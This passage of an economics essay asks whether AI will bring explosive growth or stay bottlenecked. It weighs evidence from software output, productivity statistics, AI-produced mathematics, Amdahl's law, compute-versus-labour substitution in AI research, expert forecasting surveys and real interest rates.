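Supervised agents exceeded that limit. They raised releases by 20 percent, about twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code, because they also helped with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck that had constrained autocomplete loosened when these agents arrived about three years later, and supporters of Model 1 can cite how quickly the limit moved. Supporters of Model 2 can point to the small gain in releases.

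The σ of 0.25 is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, but it only weakly supports their number. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised and don't claim to have identified the real one. The calculation also holds human effort at each stage fixed, but a programmer who writes code faster can use the time saved to check it. σ between stages of writing software may also differ a great deal from σ between goods such as housing and medicine.

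The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled, while Google's app store recovered only modestly from a long decline. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, judging by downloads or, on Apple's store, ratings. The share of apps with almost no users rose. MIT Sloan also reports no matching increase in downloads or reviews.

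Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may have too little time to find and try them. The limit would then have moved from writing code to checking it, and from there to demand. Better AI could produce better apps, but it could not give people more time to use them. App stores are an incomplete test because they leave out the software that companies write for their own use, where AI might also save money.

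### Capability and growth, side by side

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best AI score was about 5 percent in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain a change of that size.

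There was nothing similar in American productivity growth. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This rate is close to the long-run average.

| American business outside farming | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
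| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 3.6% |
| Output, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 3.7% |
| Hours worked, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 0.1% |
| Output per hour, yearly average since late 2019 | 2.2% |
| Output per hour, yearly average from 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |

The quarterly and long-run figures come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports the Bureau's preliminary release. Output rose at 3.7 percent with almost no extra hours, which could support an optimistic view, as could the improvement since 2019. But three of the years since 2019 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the pandemic disrupted both work and its measurement.

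A single quarter is also poor evidence because the estimates change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026), then raised it to 2.1 percent two months later. That revision is as large as the difference between the two long-run averages. The Bureau also cut its first-quarter estimate from 0.8 to 0.3 percent (Quartz, 2026). Earlier revisions had raised productivity growth for 2024 and 2025, but the Bureau explains that the largest came from counting fewer hours, with output unchanged.

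The fall in workers' share of business output does fit with automation. The share fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The matching rise in capital's share is one of Nordhaus's signs, though weaker competition could also explain it.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker evidence against Model 1 than it first appears. A score on 43 problems measures only one cognitive ability, and the test cannot measure ability beyond what a perfect score requires. GPT-6 Astra also came out in the last month of the quarter that the latest figures cover, so it can hardly have affected them. The figures are evidence against the view that progress on cognitive tests quickly appears in growth, but not against the view that growth will take off only once machines can do nearly everything.

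Most firms also use little or no AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures described in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect from AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

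That level of use should have only a small effect on productivity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the firms that use AI account for 22 percent of all working hours, use it for a fifth of their work and save a quarter of the time on that part. The total saving is 0.22 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1.1 percent of hours. Spread over three years, that adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which the Bureau's revisions could easily hide.

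### What AI adds through investment and through productivity

AI can raise measured output before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre itself counts as output. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the $410 billion they spent the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The $315 billion increase equals about 1 percent of US GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion.

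The true addition to American growth is smaller because the companies also build in other countries, not all of the money is for AI, and statisticians subtract imported chips from national output. Higher prices for chips or electrical equipment would also raise spending without raising real output. Investment adds to growth only when it increases, so if the four companies spent $725 billion again the next year, that spending would add nothing to growth that year.

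AI's contribution to growth through productivity is harder to estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving per task. He used existing estimates that about 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27 percent of labour costs, or 14.4 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives an increase in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

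As of late 2026, the share of tasks seems too low. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, and the experiments used chatbots from before AI agents could carry out long tasks. The estimated saving has held up better. If developers publish 30 percent more releases in the same time, each release takes 23 percent less labour. That is a little below Acemoglu's figure, even though the tools are now far more capable.

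If firms used AI for all of the exposed 20 percent of tasks, his method would give a gain of 2.9 percent. If the saving also doubled, the gain would be 5.8 percent, or roughly half a percentage point a year. That would be valuable but far from explosive growth. However, the method is designed for modest changes, and Acemoglu deliberately left out the possibility that AI transforms scientific research, because he thought it unlikely to matter within ten years. People who expect explosive growth usually rely on that possibility.

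National statistics cannot yet test the forecast. An effect of 0.07 points a year is far too small to detect, and even half a point would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes. The boom in programming does not settle the question either, because software accounts for only about 2 percent of American output. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3, producing 30 percent more software would give total output a one-time increase of about 0.4 percent.

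### Bottlenecks, delay or missing capability

Large gains on tasks and small ones everywhere else have three plausible explanations. Essential human tasks may be limiting output. Firms may need years to reorganise around AI, as they did with earlier technologies. Or AI may still be unable to do important parts of the work, even if it scores well on tests. These explanations overlap but have different implications for future growth.

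The evidence for bottlenecks is strongest in software, where gains shrink at nearly every stage and human checking has not kept up with the writing of code. But checking code is mostly cognitive work, so this bottleneck will disappear if machines learn to do it as well as the best engineers, which would fit Model 1. Limits on customers' time or on physical construction would be better evidence for Model 2, because more intelligent machines would not automatically remove them.

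The case for delay rests mostly on history. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow said that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The team that studied the software company (He and colleagues) points out that the computers of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only after a lag, once firms had retrained staff and changed how they worked. In the team's own study, developers similarly gained more the longer they used AI.

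Evidence from Demirer and colleagues points toward missing capability instead. They followed people who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within three weeks of its launch. The gain fell, levelled off for months, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. For early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study, the gain did not grow. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people gained experience while the models improved, so the data could not separate the two effects.

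Delay must be part of the explanation for the economy as a whole, since only about a fifth of firms use AI. It is less convincing as the full explanation for programmers, who adopted the tools early and use them heavily but release only modestly more software. Some mixture of bottlenecks and missing capability seems more likely in their case.

An experiment could separate the explanations better than any existing data. It would randomly assign a few hundred companies that already use AI to receive a much better model, help with reorganising their work, both, or neither. If the better model alone raises finished output, capability was missing. If reorganising alone raises it, the problem was delay. If even companies with both produce hardly any more, something else is holding them back, and records of where work piles up should show what.

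Ordinary statistics could also help test these explanations. If bottlenecks are limiting the gains, firms should spend a growing share of their budgets on the slow stages, and people who do that work should earn more. If the gains are delayed, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should get more from this year's model than similar firms that adopted it this year. A national survey that measured how many working hours involve AI, rather than whether a firm uses it, would show how much of the economy the gains could have reached. To tell the two models apart, researchers would also have to record whether each remaining bottleneck is a thinking task or a physical one, and how long it remains a bottleneck after machines can do the task.

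## AI in research: mathematics, laboratories and AI development

Research fields differ in how much they need besides thought, which allows part of the comparison between the two models that company records don't. A mathematician needs little more than time to think. A biologist also has to wait for cells to grow, and an AI researcher needs computing power to find out whether an idea works. If Model 1 is right, better machine thinking should speed up discovery in all three fields. Model 2 predicts large gains in mathematics and much smaller ones wherever experiments and equipment take up most of the time.

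### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as new results on open problems. They form 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average published result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems.

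The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. A month earlier, OpenAI had put far more effort into the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down under the standard equations. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on a proof that it can, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

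The October manuscripts include a claimed proof of the famous Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. They also include a claimed answer to a well-known question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result when International Business Times reported them in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

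About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. That figure dates from October, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave it in late November, possibly without a new count. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2 percent of the total, but that is weak evidence of the true error rate, because few people can have read the rest so quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

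Experts have found the manuscripts hard to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A senior colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)).

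As a rough estimate, if an expert needs one 40-hour week to check each manuscript, the whole collection would take about 29,000 working hours. The 372 families took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 12,000 hours if the model spent as long on each of the 4,000 problems. Even at the higher figure, people would need more than twice as long to check the answers as the model took to find them.

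Lean can remove much of the work of checking proofs. For Navier–Stokes, translating the proof into Lean took about a fifth as long as finding it, so machines may be able to check logic nearly as fast as they produce it. But Lean cannot show whether a result is new or worth knowing. People may also want to understand a proof before building on it, although a company that needs a faster algorithm could use one without understanding why it works.

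Choosing the problems could be another human bottleneck. Charles Jones gave deciding which matrix to invert as an example of a task left to humans. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions in the collection, because they are so specialised or contradict what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed those questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has started to do one of the cognitive tasks that economists expected to hold research back.

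The manuscripts are strong evidence that AI can produce original research, even if a fair number turn out to be wrong. But they give little reason to prefer either model, because both predict fast progress in mathematics. Their predictions should differ in fields where thought is a smaller part of the work.

### An enzyme and four years of laboratory work

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

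Claude may still have noticed something important that the group had missed. But if the group's account is right, the discovery depended on years of earlier laboratory work. Nobody knows how long the group would have taken without Claude, so the case can't show how much time AI saved.

Mathematicians have similar complaints about credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper, from August 2026, used ideas from recent work without citing it properly. A model can learn an earlier mathematical idea by reading about it, but in biology somebody first has to make the measurements.

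AI can replace some of those measurements. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists often needed months of experiments to determine. A drug company can now start from a prediction, but it still has to make the drug and test it in people, and clinical trials take years no matter how the company found the molecule.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl explained in 1967 why adding processors to a computer may speed up a program much less than one might hope. Some steps have to happen one after another, and extra processors do nothing for those. The same reasoning applies to research. If AI does a share p of a project s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs faster by the factor

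1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project needs eight months of thinking and two months of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes two months, so it finishes five times faster. An even better AI would not shorten it further.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI does that part 10 times faster | Speedup if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
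| 80 percent | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 100 |

Amodei's guess that AI could make biology progress about ten times faster can therefore be right only if the remaining slow steps take no more than a tenth of today's total time. In most of biology they now take much more than that, so AI would have to shorten the experiments or find ways to do without them.

Amdahl's law helps explain why instant thinking wouldn't make research instant, but it can understate the value of better thinking because it only measures how long a fixed project takes. Suppose a company spends four years designing a drug and six years testing it. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to six, a speedup of only about 1.7 times. But if better designs also doubled the share of drugs that passed their trials, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs. A laboratory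 with enough equipment could also use the time its staff saved to run more projects at once.

### Can thought replace computing power?

AI research also requires experiments. Researchers change a training method, train a model with it and see whether the model improves, which takes computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but be unable to test most of them.

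Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how far thinking can replace those tests. A researcher with more time to think might choose experiments more carefully or learn the same thing from smaller ones. The answer depends on σ, this time between research labour and computing power. If σ is above 1, the usual condition for a software explosion applies. If σ is below 1, the supply of computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ alone to exceed 1, and a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this possible bottleneck out of its model.

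Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as researchers became more expensive relative to computing power. Their baseline version gives a σ of 2.58, so a 10 percent rise in relative wages goes with about 28 percent more computing power per employee. Their alternative version gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thought would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

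The two versions give different results because they count computing power differently. The baseline counts raw calculations, which became much cheaper while wages rose. Companies shifted their spending toward computing, as one would expect if computing were a good substitute for researchers.

The alternative is to count experiments close in size to a company's largest models. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper but a large experiment needs a thousand times as many calculations, each experiment costs 100 times as much. Counted this way, the price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

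Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rely on only 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked annual figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data, which is a serious problem for the version that tries to measure the effect of such experiments.

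*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though the two sources may define experiments differently. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant over time, but nobody knows whether it did.

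Whitfill and Wu have better data for the baseline, but if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. The change gives some support to the idea that experiments are a bottleneck. A company could test this directly by randomly varying the staff and computing power its research teams get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

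### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several other figures, most of which also come from the companies themselves.

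| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | About 8 times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at choosing what to do in AI research | 64 percent in April 2026, against 50 percent for the models of 2025 | Anthropic |
| Speedup reported by the company's own technical staff | About 4 times | Anthropic |
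| Speedup reported by technical workers in a survey | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
| Share of research computing spent on AI coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

These figures all suggest that AI is speeding up research, but they don't measure by how much. Programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, so the reported speedups could be very inaccurate. The amount of code written is also a poor measure, because increases in code lead to considerably smaller increases in finished software. OpenAI's hundredfold increase could be a rise from 0.1 to 10 percent of its research computing, or from 0.001 to 0.1 percent.

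Anthropic also says it has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. One should expect this from Amdahl's law. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads had taken 26 percent of the time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times faster. To double the pace, AI would have to make at least half of the work instantaneous. A rapid rise in automation can therefore have little effect on the pace of research for a while, then a much larger effect as the share of work done by humans gets small.

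Ramez Naam, a technologist whom Vinding places near Model 2, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat. If he is right, AI may be getting better at many parts of research without getting better at research as a whole.

### Two papers that AI agents failed to write

The most detailed evidence on whole research projects comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, the team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing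 power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering had gone well. With almost no technical help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

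The agents' judgement was much worse. They started with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents mostly added caveats to their claims instead of changing course. In a repeat of one project, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes.

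Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Two team members, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so they had a published view on the wider question. The team released the reviews and, for one of the projects, the agents' work, so that others could judge the results. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

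Neither agent ran short of money or computing power, so their failure is evidence of missing cognitive ability more than of a physical bottleneck. This is consistent with Model 1, because an AI with better judgement might succeed with the same resources. The failure fits less well with the idea that machines are about to surpass people at everything at once, since OpenAI's model was solving open problems in mathematics only a few months later.

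One likely reason for the contrast is that mathematical problems have a clear standard for success. A computer can often check whether a proof is correct, and companies can train AI much more easily on tasks where a computer can score each attempt. In open-ended research, someone has to decide what would count as an answer and when to give up on an idea.

Kirgis and colleagues point to one way around this. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting their papers. If AI is better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it, companies could use its reviews to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would also reject good ones.

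### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, examines whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. It measures AI with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

In recent years, research effort at AI companies and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled every year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that, in the long run, tripling research effort triples software efficiency. Past data imply that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must in turn triple research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

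Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff now work four times as fast, each point has added about 9 percent to their speed. That is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

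The conclusion is reasonable but sensitive to the inputs. The lower rows of this table change one assumption at a time, using other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Assumptions | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' main figures | 9% | 15% |
| Staff work 2 times faster, as at the top of METR's range | 4% | 15% |
| Staff work 4 times faster but make up only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
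| Software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

The last row reverses the conclusion. The average of 9 percent could also hide a recent acceleration. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold speedup came from the latest five points, each of those points added about 15 percent, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge great uncertainty and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

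Even if the loop passes the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI may improve some parts of the software much more than others, and some parts have little room left to improve. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. In such cases, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

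### From faster AI to a faster economy

If AI development did speed up sharply, AI would probably improve most at the tasks that further AI development, such as writing and testing code. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad ones that raise output across the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while economic growth does not. They suggest that AI could solve old mathematical puzzles and make computational breakthroughs in new materials while progress in messier fields remains slow.

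Narrow progress could still spread. An AI system working to raise its test scores might discover how to learn a new job from a handful of examples, which would be useful almost anywhere. Supporters of Model 1 can reasonably hope for a discovery like this. But little of the progress has reached ordinary firms so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

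Faster AI development would also have to spread beyond software to cause explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that automated research would transform growth by itself, and the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years assumes some automation of research in other sectors too. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance of sustaining accelerating AI progress at about 50 percent through better software alone, about 65 percent through better chip technology alone, and 80 percent through producing more chips. The estimate is highest for the feedback loop that depends most on factories, which fits poorly with the view that intelligence is the only real constraint.

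AI companies can expand for some time without waiting for the rest of the economy. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help produce better models. Difficulty getting permission to build data centres may slow this down. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

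The size of the economy sets a firmer limit. If Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon kept increasing their investment by 77 percent a year, the rate they planned for 2026, it would exceed the United States' current annual output by 2033. That growth would have to slow well before then unless AI had also made the rest of the economy grow much faster.

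## What experts and markets expect

A forecast of economic growth depends on how capable the forecaster expects AI to become and how they think such AI would affect growth. Suppose one forecaster sees a 10 percent chance of superhuman AI, and expects growth of 30 percent if it arrives and 2 percent if it doesn't. Another is certain that superhuman AI is coming but thinks growth would only reach 4.8 percent. Both expect growth of 4.8 percent on average, although the first forecaster's view is close to Model 1 and the second's is close to Model 2.

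Conditional forecasts can separate the two beliefs. A researcher asks every forecaster to assume the same level of AI capability, then asks only about growth.

### Growth if machines surpass people

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports probably the most detailed survey of this kind, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

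Participants considered three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It finishes years of research in months or days, surpasses every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues stressed that the scenarios describe what AI could do, not how widely people use it.

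The table gives each group's median forecast for yearly growth in American output.

| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

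Every group's median is far below 30 percent. The American economy grew by about 4.1 percent a year between 1951 and 1973, so the economists expect slower growth with superhuman AI than the country had during the post-war boom. Participants also gave a growth rate that they thought actual growth had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the median answer was 7 percent among economists and 9.3 percent among AI specialists.

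Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, possible social unrest, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Most of these reasons fit Model 2.

Their other answers suggest that they were not imagining full automation. In the rapid scenario, they expected people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. They expected 55 percent of adults still to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent now. If machines had by then been able to do most tasks as cheaply as people for 20 years, that many people would probably keep working only if adoption was very slow or some essential tasks still needed them. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about a fully automated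 economy, the case in which the theory most clearly predicts a growth explosion.

In the rapid scenario, AI and robots also both improve, so we can't tell from the answers which one forecasters thought would matter more. A better test of Model 1 would add a scenario in which AI surpassed everyone at every cognitive task but robots did not improve. If forecasters expected nearly as much growth in that scenario as in one that also had excellent robots, they would be treating cognition as the main limit on growth.

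### Disagreement when everyone assumes the same AI

The economists disagreed more when they assumed rapid AI progress. The middle half of their growth forecasts for 2025–2029 ranged from 2.0 to 3.0 percent in their overall view, and from 2.9 to 4.5 percent in the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues also calculated where the variation in the economists' forecasts came from. About 84 percent came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own answers, 16.1 percent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. By this measure, about 98 percent of the disagreement between economists remains when they all assume the same AI scenario. That fits Fisher and Severini's view that people differ mostly over the effects of technology, and conflicts with Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree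 about AI and not about economics.

The 98 percent figure partly reflects how little growth these economists expect from rapid AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, the difference between those two probabilities changes expected growth by about 0.13 points, but if it brought growth of 30 percent, the change would be almost four points. Cunningham could therefore still be right about people who agree that such AI would transform the economy.

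The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. This probably makes little difference, because the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart.

### How much weight expert opinion deserves

The sample is small and may not be representative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and about 3 percent completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and region hardly changed the results, but people willing to spend eight hours on such a survey may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

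Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may also have pulled forecasts toward the past by displaying historical data prominently beside each question. Growth modellers can reach very different answers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom the survey paper cites, gave roughly even odds in 2024 of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Such growth would be well above the survey medians, though a median near 4 percent is compatible with some chance of much faster growth.

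Expert forecasts of AI itself have a poor record. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts also vary with the question. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for AI to outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the need to put AI to use across the economy. The 69-year gap might also come from how the researchers understood the two questions.

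Underestimating AI does not by itself explain the low growth forecasts. If every economist in the survey had been certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 would have risen only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. A separate panel run by the institute gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in February 2026, yet its economic forecasts were similar.

However, people who keep being surprised by what AI can do may also have too narrow an idea of how firms could use it. Superforecasters have shown that they can predict elections and wars over a year or so, but that is weak evidence that they can predict growth in 2050. Economists know a great deal about how past technologies spread, but those technologies needed people to install and run them. The survey is good evidence that most informed people doubt that superhuman AI would bring explosive growth, but much weaker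 evidence that they are right, since nobody has seen an economy with superhuman AI.

### The test from interest rates

Financial markets provide another kind of forecast, from people who lose money if they are wrong. This forecast can be read from real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, and some will want to borrow so they can spend part of their future income now. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, real rates should rise. They should also rise if people fear that AI will kill everyone, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to live to see.

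A simple version of the standard theory is

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ × g + p

where ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

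Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. They pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either markets were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and a later version found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real rates. Earlier studies, often using shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

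Low interest rates are stronger evidence against near-certain explosive growth than against a modest chance of it. A bond that will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years costs about $55 at a real yield of 2 percent. If investors see a 10 percent chance that by then everyone will be dead, or so rich that the $100 is worth nothing to them, the price falls by a tenth, to about $50, and the yield rises only to about 2.4 percent. Even a 50 percent chance would raise it only to 4.4 percent. Rates could therefore look much the same even if investors shared Davidson's 2021 view that explosive growth this century has at least a 10 percent chance.

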